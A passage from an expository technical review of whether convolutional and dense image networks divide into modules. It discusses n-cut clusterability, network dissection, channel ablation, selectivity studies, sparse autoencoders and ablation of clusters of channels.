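| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 |
| | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 |
| | pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 |
| | dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 |

The dense networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies in every run, and dropout widened the gap. The same was true on Fashion-MNIST. Pruning 90% of the edges lowered the n-cut, as expected, but it did the same for the shuffled copies. To test whether the pattern of surviving connections explained the remaining difference, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights of some pruned networks. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones but higher than the trained networks, so both the choice of connections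 and the sizes of their weights contributed.

The result for dense networks does not always hold. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which also covered dense networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and used four groups. Without dropout, only one of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all their copies. Test accuracy was only about 42% for these networks.

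The small convolutional networks reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST, so poor learning can't explain their n-cut scores. Without pruning, they were about as divisible as their shuffled copies, although three of the ten comparable runs on Fashion-MNIST were more divisible than all 50 copies. After pruning, no run on either dataset was more divisible than all its shuffled copies, under any form of regularization. The pruned MNIST runs without dropout were less divisible than their shuffled copies, with an n-cut about eleven standard deviations above the copies' mean. Neyshabur's β-LASSO produced local wiring between pixels by penalizing connections, but a similar penalty did not separate channels in these small networks.

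Penalties on the weights had effects that Filan and colleagues call irregular. An L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight, never produced relative clusterability in any of these image classifiers. An L2 penalty, proportional to the square, produced it in all ten unpruned small convolutional networks, with an n-cut of 8.05 on MNIST against 10.25 for the shuffled copies. This relative clusterability vanished when the researchers pruned the same networks. They also warn that some of the clusterability is spurious. In dense networks with an L2 penalty, the n-cut sometimes fell almost to zero because a few units had become nearly disconnected, and the researchers retrained those networks until this stopped happening.

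The shuffled copies can also be misleading. Shuffling the VGG networks trained without dropout lowered their n-cut from about 8 to below 4, probably because a few very large weights dominate these layers. Shuffling scatters those weights at random, which creates small groups of channels with little connection to the rest. In the trained network, the large weights may meet at the same highly connected channels and keep the graph connected. If so, a network can fail the test because its largest weights form a connected path through it, which isn't really a defect. The failure would still mean that the channels don't fall into separate groups, but not that they mix more than randomly wired channels would.

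VGG was relatively clusterable only with both dropout and pruning. After pruning, all five runs with dropout but no L2 penalty were relatively clusterable, as were four of the five that combined dropout with an L2 penalty. Without pruning, only one of 25 runs was. Filan and colleagues point out that pruning, unlike dropout, is not standard practice.

### The ImageNet exception

They also tested six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They did not prune these networks, but every one still had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

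| Network | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% |

This is the best evidence in the study for channel groups in ordinary convolutional networks, but some of the differences are small. ResNet-34's n-cut is less than 1% below that of its shuffled copies. That gap is more than 50 standard deviations only because the copies hardly differ from one another. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffled copies score almost the same, so nearly all of its divisibility comes from the connections its designers chose rather than from what it learned.

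It isn't clear why VGG-16 passes the test on ImageNet while a version of it usually fails on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in their data, number of classes and training details. The ImageNet results also come from only one trained copy of each network, whereas the CIFAR-10 results come from repeated runs. One guess is that a thousand classes give channels more to specialize in. That would suggest that the task causes the groups, since both networks have local wiring.

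### Tasks built for two streams

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters appear when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this in dense networks, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In the "halves-same" dataset, both digits belong to the same class, and the network outputs that class. In "halves-diff", the digits are independent, and the network outputs the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and an 8 give 5. The second task favors processing each half separately and combining the results late.

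Relative clusterability was higher for halves-diff than for halves-same. Among pruned networks, the average n-cut was 0.11 below that of the shuffled copies for halves-same and 0.72 below for halves-diff. With clothing pictures, the two gaps were much closer, at 0.35 for halves-same and 0.41 for halves-diff, and the n-cut itself was slightly higher for halves-diff.

This design would not work for a convolutional network because the same filters cover both halves of the image, so one set of channels can read both digits. Pooling also makes the channels less sensitive to which side a digit is on. The researchers therefore stacked the two pictures in separate input channels, like the red and green parts of a colour photograph. The resulting "stack-same" and "stack-diff" datasets otherwise follow the same rules.

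A convolutional network could solve stack-diff with two streams of 32 channels that meet only in the dense layers. With uniform weights inside each stream, twelve groups would score 10, against 11 for complete mixing, so perfect separation would lower the score by about one point. The unpruned stack-diff networks scored between 0.15 and 0.18 lower than the stack-same networks, and only about 0.04 lower than their own shuffled copies. Four of the ten stack-diff networks scored lower than all 50 of their copies, compared with none of the stack-same networks. After pruning, none did in either condition. The task therefore moved the networks in the predicted direction, but they remained far from forming two separate streams.

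Other tests of the same idea gave mixed results. Dense networks that learned 512 polynomials built from eight shared terms became strongly clusterable, with an n-cut of 8.01 after pruning, compared with 9.30 for the shuffled copies. However, networks trained on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on each dataset alone. The mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either dataset if different parts of a network specialize in different kinds of input. Dense networks trained on random images became relatively clusterable only when they memorized the labels.

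### Giving training a head start

Even if ordinary training doesn't separate channels, it might preserve a separation that exists at the start. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags. They then weakened connections between units with different tags and strengthened those between units with the same tag, keeping the average size of the weights the same.

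Dense networks given more clusterable starting weights were still more clusterable after training. After training and pruning on MNIST, their n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with the usual starting weights, and they were no less accurate. In the small convolutional networks, the effect was slight. All ten unpruned runs had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, but only by 0.09 to 0.13, and after pruning none did. VGG was no more clusterable than its shuffled copies, with or without pruning.

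Some of this contrast probably comes from the networks' different starting weights. Relative to other connections, same-tag connections in the dense networks started about 7.7 times as strong as under the usual scheme, compared with 3.5 times in the convolutional networks. A fair comparison would use the same ratio for both.

The researchers also tried directly penalizing hard-to-divide graphs during training. In a small dense network, this raised the share of pruned runs that were more divisible than all their shuffled copies from four in ten to seven in ten, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They report no success with this method in convolutional networks either.

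### A score that can change when the function does not

Because of this penalty, Filan and colleagues had to deal with a weakness in any measure based on raw weights. If the nonlinear function only replaces negative values with zero, multiplying all the weights into a unit (and its constant) by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

But the rescaling changes the graph. Suppose a unit has one incoming connection from group A and one outgoing connection to group B, both of weight 1, so it belongs equally to both groups. After the rescaling, its edge to A has weight 10 and its edge to B has weight 0.1, so it appears to belong clearly to A. Training could therefore lower the penalty by rescaling alone, so the researchers fixed the scale of each unit's incoming weights when they used the penalty. The other experiments don't reward such rescaling,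 but their scores still depend partly on a scale that makes no difference to what the network computes.

The choice of measure may matter even more. Filan has reportedly said that rerunning the experiments with a different measure of modularity showed no more modularity than chance would produce. This account is second-hand and includes no numbers, so it can't overturn the published results, but it deserves some weight because Filan has reason to defend them. Filan's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, repeats the n-cut results without mentioning the rerun alongside them, and lists a comparison of clustering algorithms as future work. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is safest to treat the results as findings about n-cut and spectral clustering, which may not hold for modularity in general.

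### Responding alike and acting alike

Connection weights also don't show how channels respond to data. A channel can have large weights but never activate on real images, and two unconnected channels can respond to the same things. Filan's dissertation therefore also builds graphs from activity. Each edge's strength is the squared rank correlation between two units' responses over a set of images, and edges can join units in any two layers. The calculation first sums the sizes of a channel's responses over all positions, so these graphs have no spatial information either. Ablation is needed to test whether the groups matter to the network's output.

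Activity brings a new ambiguity, because there are two ways for units to be similar. Two units might respond to the same images, while one of them raises the score for "3" and the other raises the score for "8". They are alike in what drives them but not in what they do. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the first kind of similarity upstream and the second downstream. They defined two measures of each kind. One upstream and one downstream measure are

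$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij}=\left|\operatorname{cov}(h_i,h_j)\right|,\qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij}=\frac1K\left|\sum_{n=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L_n}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

where $h_i$ is the response of unit $i$, and $L_n$ is the network's error on the $n$th of $K$ images. The first measure is large when two units rise and fall together. The second is large when the effect of changing one unit depends on the level of the other, which is close to what one would want to know about a module. The remaining two measures compare how small changes in the pixels affect the units, and how small changes in the units affect the network's outputs. With and without normalization, this made eight measures in all.

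For each measure, Lange and colleagues divided the units of a layer into the groups that maximize $Q$, the score that Béna and Goodman calculated for wiring. Applied to similarity, it is

$$Q=\sum_{g}\left(e_g-a_g^2\right)$$

where $e_g$ is the share of all similarity that lies between members of group $g$, and $a_g$ is the share that involves its members at all, counting each pair once from either side. Two equal groups with nothing in common again score 0.5.

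They trained 270 dense networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. The upstream measures mostly gave similar groupings of units, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families' groupings had little in common. The researchers had expected all eight measures to agree broadly. The difference between the families was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

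Units that respond alike therefore do not necessarily do one job together, even in a small network on an easy task. Lange and colleagues did not test convolutional networks, but there is no obvious reason why channels would be different, since an ordinary convolution lets each channel in the next layer combine the current ones in its own way. A cluster of channels that all respond to fur is evidence about the inputs to a possible module, but provides very little evidence about its outputs.

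Their second result changes how the n-cut table should be interpreted. Dropout raised $Q$ more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures, although they had predicted that it would reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that when dropout silences one, another can supply similar information. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout raised clusterability in the weights. If they are right, the clearest positive results for dense networks and for VGG partly reflect duplicated units, which share a function but do not divide a task among specialized parts.

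### How separate the groups are

Even in the clearest positive results, the groups are heavily connected to each other. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, despite its title, calls the trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Dividing the later n-cuts by twelve gives the share of a typical group's edge weight that leads out of the group. This share is about 53% in the pruned VGG networks with dropout, compared with 66% in their shuffled copies, and 65% in the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, compared with 68%. Béna and Goodman's two halves specialized, by two of the three measures, only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. These percentages are not directly comparable, since one experiment counts connections between two halves and the other adds up weight between twelve groups, but the gap is large enough to make functional separation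 doubtful on the basis of weights alone.

A failure to find groups is not conclusive either, because the nodes in all these graphs are single units or channels. Filan's dissertation suggests using other nodes, such as combinations of channels that an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) extracts from a layer's activity. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, tasks separated along directions that combine units, but not into groups of units. A convolutional network organized this way could have an n-cut near 11 and still contain separable parts.

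## Evidence from reading and ablating single channels

Graphs of weights and activity show which channels can be grouped, but not what each channel does. Researchers study that by comparing a channel's responses with concepts people can name, or by ablating the channel. A module would normally be a group of channels with a separate job, and one channel that matches a concept isn't such a group. But if the network relied on most of its channels for one concept each, a single channel could count as a very small module.

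### Matching channels to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label channels automatically. They first collected images in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each channel, the method then works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's map of responses.
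2. Find the threshold that the response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold. Call this region $M$.
4. For each concept, with labelled region $L$, compute the intersection over union, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

5. Give the channel the label of its best-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

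A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, which Bau and colleagues call unique detectors.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the channel's region and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, a channel passes with only 7.7% of its region on the concept. That is about 15 times what chance would give, but the other 92% of the region is on something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) similarly objects that the best published examples reach an overlap of only 30%, and that few channels pass even the 4% cut-off in ResNet, the network that scored best.

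People mostly accept the automatic labels in late layers. In an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, raters agreed with earlier human descriptions for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer. For those channels, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels match concepts better than other directions in a layer's activity. They multiplied the 256 responses at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation $Q$, so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of all 256 channels. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it by applying $Q^\top$ first.

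The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. The concepts therefore line up with single channels much more often than with random mixtures, though the layer's accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment. The test doesn't show that channels are the best directions to read, since it compares them only with random ones.

### Removing the channels that matter most for a class

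A channel can match a concept even if the network doesn't use that channel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined whether a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene uses such channels. One of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the training labels. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on this channel separated the two airplane classes from all others with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

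They then set channels to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the rest. They ranked the channels by importance on the training images and measured the drop in performance on separate images, so the selection could not inflate the result. For "ski resort", the four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

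| Channels left in the layer | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results for other classes were similar. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

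This is half of a double dissociation for each class, and a strong one. But the classes share channels. The 365 lists of 20 have 7,300 entries and the layer has only 512 channels, so the average channel is on about 14 lists. The channels that matched concepts best were also the ones that mattered to many classes. Snow is presumably as useful for recognizing a glacier as for a ski resort, so each class depends on a combination of shared parts rather than a separate part of its own.

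Bau and colleagues also tested convolutional networks that generate pictures. Removing 20 tree channels erased more than half of the tree area from pictures of churches and left other objects intact. Activating 20 door channels could add a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The door channels' effect depended on the surroundings, so they do not work independently of the rest of the network.

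### The dispute over selective channels

A channel is class-selective if it responds much more to one class than to the others. Morcos and others (2018) found that a channel's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance to overall accuracy, and warned that studying selective channels might be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure.

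A study of AlexNet and ResNet-18 silenced one channel at a time. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, silencing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But for more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, silencing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. Silencing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less and accuracy on the worst-affected class more, so both groups of researchers were right about what they had measured.

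The largest of 365 accuracy drops, each measured on 200 test images, will be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues also silenced random mixtures of channels, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when single channels were silenced. This comparison is better evidence because both measurements have the same bias. They also removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten channels this way lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

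Knowing what a channel responds to helps only moderately in predicting what removing it will break. A simple classifier, given each channel's match to the labelled concepts, correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 39% of channels in networks it had not been fitted to. Chance accuracy would be well under 1%.

Ablation can't establish whether training *needs* selective channels, because it damages a network that has already come to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. For each channel they computed

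$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's mean response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean response to all the others (they also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The index is 0 for a channel that treats all classes alike and 1 for a channel that responds to only one. They added the average index to the training objective, with a sign and strength of their choosing, and trained each network 20 times per setting.

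| Network and data | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.57% |
| | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | reduced 2.5 times | no change |
| | reduced about 20 times | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 5 times | 0.5 points lower |
| | reduced 10 times | about 1 point lower |

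Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tried, and at a strong setting ResNet-18 fell to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single channels to mixtures of channels. They searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective as the pressure increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best mixtures stayed about the same, so a class-by-class code may have survived near the output.

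An index of 0.35 means that a channel's average response to the class that activates it most is only about twice its average response to the other classes. A channel that responded equally to 100 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, and not at all to the rest, would score 0.34. The typical channel was therefore not a class detector even before anyone suppressed its selectivity. A channel with a low index can still be readable, because a concept such as "grass" or "striped" can appear in many classes.

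This makes the two results easier to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network relies on particular channels for particular classes, but training can also find equally accurate solutions that do so much less. The second finding matters more for the question of local wiring. ResNet-18 reached the same accuracy with a mean selectivity of 0.35 or 0.12 while its wiring stayed the same, so the wiring does not determine how specialized its channels become.

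Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, considered how strongly a unit responds on average as well as how selective it is. For each class, they sorted the units of every layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and activity. They then silenced one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the thousand ImageNet classes. In all four networks they tested, silencing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places, while "junco", a small bird, never fell more than 60. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, several other groups mattered too.

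Simple linear classifiers trained to read the class from each group's activity worked well both for units that respond strongly to the class and for units that respond less to it than to other classes. Silencing the less responsive units had no effect on the network's ability to recognize the class, so the class information they carried was not necessary for recognizing it.

### What to put in place of a silenced channel

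All these ablations replace the silenced channel's responses with zero. Other ablations use the channel's average response or its response to another randomly chosen image (resampling), and the choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose channel A responds with 10 to every image, so it carries no information. Channel B responds with 3 to cats and 0 to everything else. A unit in the next layer computes $g(A+B-10)$, where $g$ replaces negative values with zero, so its output is 3 for cats and 0 otherwise. If we set A to zero, the unit computes $g(B-10)$, which is 0 for every image, and the network can no longer detect cats. This makes A look like a cat channel. If we instead set A to its average of 10, or to its response to another image, the unit's output stays the same.

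Replacing a channel with its average can also mislead. Suppose channel C responds with 20 to the 5% of images that contain snow, and with 0 to the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never takes. If a later unit computes $g(C-5)$, replacing C with either its average or zero makes the network miss all the snow. Resampling makes it miss snow in 95% of the snowy images and falsely detect it in 5% of the others, which tests something different. Each resampled value is realistic on its own, but resampling can combine the snow from one image with the palm trees from another.

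For channels like C, zero is the normal value and means that the concept is absent. Object detectors in late layers probably behave much like this, so zeroing them is a reasonable test. Zeroing is less suitable for the highly active groups in the experiment by Hayne and colleagues, because zero is an unusual value for those units and could itself do damage. Repeating the experiment with average values in place of zeros would help to show how much.

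### Why readable channels don't point to local wiring

The rotation test shows that training puts concepts on single channels more often than on random mixtures. Local connectivity doesn't explain this, but the nonlinear function might, because it acts on each channel separately. If two channels have sums of 1 and −1 before this function, replacing negative values with zero gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, but swapping the two channels before the function and swapping them back afterward would not. The function therefore treats the channel axes differently from other directions, and training can make use of that.

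Dense networks apply the same function unit by unit, so by this argument, their units should be readable too. The experiments above didn't isolate the nonlinearity, so this is still only an argument. Bau and colleagues (2017) found that batch normalization, the rescaling of channels between layers, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy stayed at about 50%. They suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its internal axes more easily during training.

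Several other changes affected the number or kind of detectors without any change in how local the connections were:

- Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on objects, perhaps because a scene contains several objects.
- An AlexNet trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors.
- Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 channels produced many more detectors, but going on to 2,048 added few new concepts.
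- In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), pushing the filters to differ from one another gave a ResNet-34 more unique detectors in every layer.
- Applying dropout to whole channels left far fewer readable ones in the affected layer, as Zhou and colleagues found.

Local wiring does give each channel a map of where it responds in the image. Dissection compares this map with the region where a concept appears. A hidden unit in an ordinary dense network produces a single number for the whole image, so dissection can't score it. A high count of detectors is therefore not evidence that convolutional networks are more readable than dense ones. A fair comparison would apply a whole-image test, like the one for the airplane channel, to both kinds of network and then measure the damage to each class.

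AlexNet provides a small hint that units can become selective and important without local connections of their own. For "junco", the group whose removal did the most damage was in the second-to-last layer, which is dense. The units in this group are selective, but they still get their input from a convolutional network.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers might seem a better comparison. They divide an image into patches and use attention, which lets each patch draw on information from every other patch. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers, using 767 units and more than 1,900 paid participants.

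Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. This is close to the test a label should pass, since people have to predict how the unit responds to new images. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The transformer (ViT) and the recent ConvNeXt both scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Since ConvNeXt is convolutional, the small differences don't match the division between local and global wiring.

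The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the convolutional networks with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, scores dropped sharply.

Similar scores don't show that local wiring is irrelevant either, because the transformers also process images fairly locally. The transformer units in the experiment come from layers that apply the same small dense network to each patch separately, as a convolution with a 1 by 1 filter does. Only attention moves information between patches, and it becomes fairly local with training. Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, measured how much each pixel affects the centre of each layer. Before training, the attention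 step drew almost evenly on the whole image, apart from the central patch. After training, it drew mainly on nearby pixels, and receptive fields grew from layer to layer much as they do in convolutional networks. The experiment therefore compares built-in locality with learned locality, and can't isolate the effect of locality itself.

### Features spread over several channels

Many channels respond to several unrelated things, and researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have channels by giving each feature a combination of channels. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. It approximates the activity $x$ at one position as

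$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction that can mix many channels, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, and a penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. There are usually several times more directions than channels.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had found a family of channels that each detect curves at one orientation, but some orientations had no channel. The autoencoder found features for several of these missing orientations. It also split up a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. This produced two features that each respond to one of the curves and a weaker feature that responds to both, which shrank as the sparsity penalty increased. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic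 survey.

InceptionV1's designers also divided the channels in its later layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay inside one branch. Some nearly did, especially curve detectors, but even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Many others were spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features that extend over more than one layer. Since features can spread across even these built-in branches, there is little reason to expect them to stay within groups of channels that the architecture doesn't separate.

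The newest results suggest that even a single direction can be too small a unit. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a method that switches whole blocks of directions on and off together, so that a feature can be a curved surface with its own internal coordinates. On artificial data with known surfaces, the three versions of the method recovered between 93% and 97% of each surface's variance, while a standard sparse autoencoder broke the surfaces into fragments and recovered about 53%. In InceptionV1, the well-known curve channels turned out to be readings from one continuous surface of curves, so silencing one of them removes a slice of a shared representation rather than a separate part. Fel and colleagues also found such surfaces for shadows and lighting in DINOv3, a family built mainly on vision transformers, so this kind of organization doesn't seem to depend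 on convolution.

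## Evidence from ablating groups of channels

Clustering a network's weights groups its channels but doesn't show what each group does, and silencing channels one at a time can miss a function that several channels share. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) combined the two methods by clustering trained networks and then ablating whole clusters to see what stopped working. All five researchers had also worked on the n-cut study, and they used the same kind of spectral clustering.

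### What they removed and what they measured

They divided small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet networks into 32. A cluster can span several layers, so they split each one into single-layer pieces and tested every piece separately. In all their results, "cluster" means one of these pieces.

To ablate a cluster, they set every weight into or out of its units to zero. In a convolutional network a unit is a whole channel. They then scored the damage on test images in two ways:

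- **Importance** is the overall accuracy lost.
- **Class coherence** is the loss on the worst-hit class minus the loss on the least-hit class. If removing a cluster costs 12 points on images of the digit 4, 1 point on images of 0, and something in between on the other digits, the score is 11.

Removing part of a layer usually does some damage, and removing a larger part usually does more. For each cluster, the researchers therefore drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and ablated those too. They left out clusters that had only one unit or filled an entire layer.

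### Ranks and averages

A cluster and its 19 random groups make 20 groups in all. If the cluster does the most damage of the 20, it gets the percentile $p$ = 0.025. Second place gets 0.075, and so on down to 0.975 for last place. The Fisher statistic averages the logarithms of these percentiles over a network's $n$ clusters:

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If the clusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and $F$ would average 0.98. A cluster ranked first adds 3.69 to the sum and one ranked last adds only 0.03, so a few very damaging clusters can raise $F$ a lot.

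The effect measure uses the size of the damage instead of its rank. If $x$ is the cluster's score and $m$ is the mean score of its random groups, the measure is

$$E=\frac{2x}{x+m}$$

averaged over all clusters. A cluster that costs 6 points of accuracy, where random groups cost 4 on average, gets 12/10 = 1.2. A value of 1 means no difference, and the possible range is 0 to 2.

The two summaries can point in opposite directions. Suppose a network has ten clusters. Three of them do twice as much damage as the average random group and rank first of 20. The other seven do half as much damage as the average random group and rank 16th. Then

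$$F=\frac{3(3.69)+7(0.25)}{10}\approx1.29,\qquad E=\frac{3(1.33)+7(0.67)}{10}\approx0.87$$

This network has more important clusters than chance would produce according to the Fisher statistic, but its typical cluster matters less than a random group according to the effect measure.

This could easily happen in a real network. Suppose only eight of a layer's 64 channels are crucial, and clustering puts those eight together. Removing that cluster severely harms performance, while removing any other cluster has almost no effect. A random group of eight contains one crucial channel on average, so removing most random groups does some damage. Hod and colleagues count a high $F$ with a low $E$ as a positive result because the clustering has found some groups worth studying. That is reasonable for a screening method, but it is weaker evidence that the network as a whole divides into parts with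 separate functions.

### Dense and convolutional networks on MNIST

The small dense and convolutional networks were much like those in the n-cut study. The researchers clustered each network in four ways, using either the weights or the correlations between units' responses, and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. The table gives the importance results over five training runs of each network.

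| Clusters based on | Dense, $F$ | Dense, $E$ | Convolutional, $F$ | Convolutional, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.29 | 0.837 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 2.05 | 1.061 | 1.10 | 0.814 |
| Activity, whole network | 1.46 | 0.883 | 1.73 | 1.078 |
| Activity, layer by layer | 1.69 | 0.929 | 1.46 | 0.939 |

With weight-based clusters from the whole network, the dense network looks clearly more specialized than the convolutional one. Ablating a single cluster with $E$ = 1.123 does about 28% more damage than ablating its random groups does on average, and ablating one with $E$ = 0.837 does about 28% less. Both Fisher statistics are well above chance, so even the convolutional network has some unusually important clusters.

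The results for activity-based clusters were different. When Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network at once, the convolutional network looked more modular on both measures, although its effect measure of 1.078 is within the margin of error of 1. When they clustered layer by layer, the dense network had the higher Fisher statistic and the effect measures were almost equal. They saw no clear overall difference between their four ways of clustering, but in this comparison the choice determines which architecture looks more modular.

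Even if all four methods had agreed, the comparison could not have isolated the effect of local wiring, because the two networks differ in too many other ways. The dense network has 1,024 hidden units in four layers, while the convolutional network has 192 channels in three. The convolutional network also has pooling and a dense layer of 128 units, which the clustering leaves out. It trained for half as many passes through the data, yet reached 99.1% to 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.6% to 98.2% for the dense networks.

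The word "neuron" also refers to different things in the two networks. Silencing one unit in a dense network removes a single number, whereas silencing a channel in a convolutional network removes a response at every position, which is several hundred numbers in the early layers of a network for MNIST's 28 by 28 images.

As in the n-cut study, only the dense graph can contain clusters that form around image regions. Hod and colleagues found such clusters in dense networks that add two digits placed side by side. Almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one half of the image and was far more selective than random groups were. A controlled test would train locally connected and dense networks of equal size on the same data and ablate the same kind of unit in each.

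### Larger convolutional networks

The VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a convolutional network, gave the clearest positive result for importance. For weight-based clusters from the whole network, the Fisher statistic was 2.54 and the effect measure was 1.205, which corresponds to about 50% more damage from ablating a cluster than from ablating a random group. The effect measure was also above 1 for the other three kinds of clusters.

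The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet were more like the ten-cluster example. Their Fisher statistics were all significantly above chance, from 1.15 to 1.56 for VGG and from 1.29 to 1.42 for ResNet-18, but their effect measures were all below 1. ResNet-18 had the largest relative gap from its shuffled copies of any ImageNet network in the n-cut study, but its typical cluster mattered slightly less than a random group, so a cleaner division of the weights was not accompanied by more important clusters.

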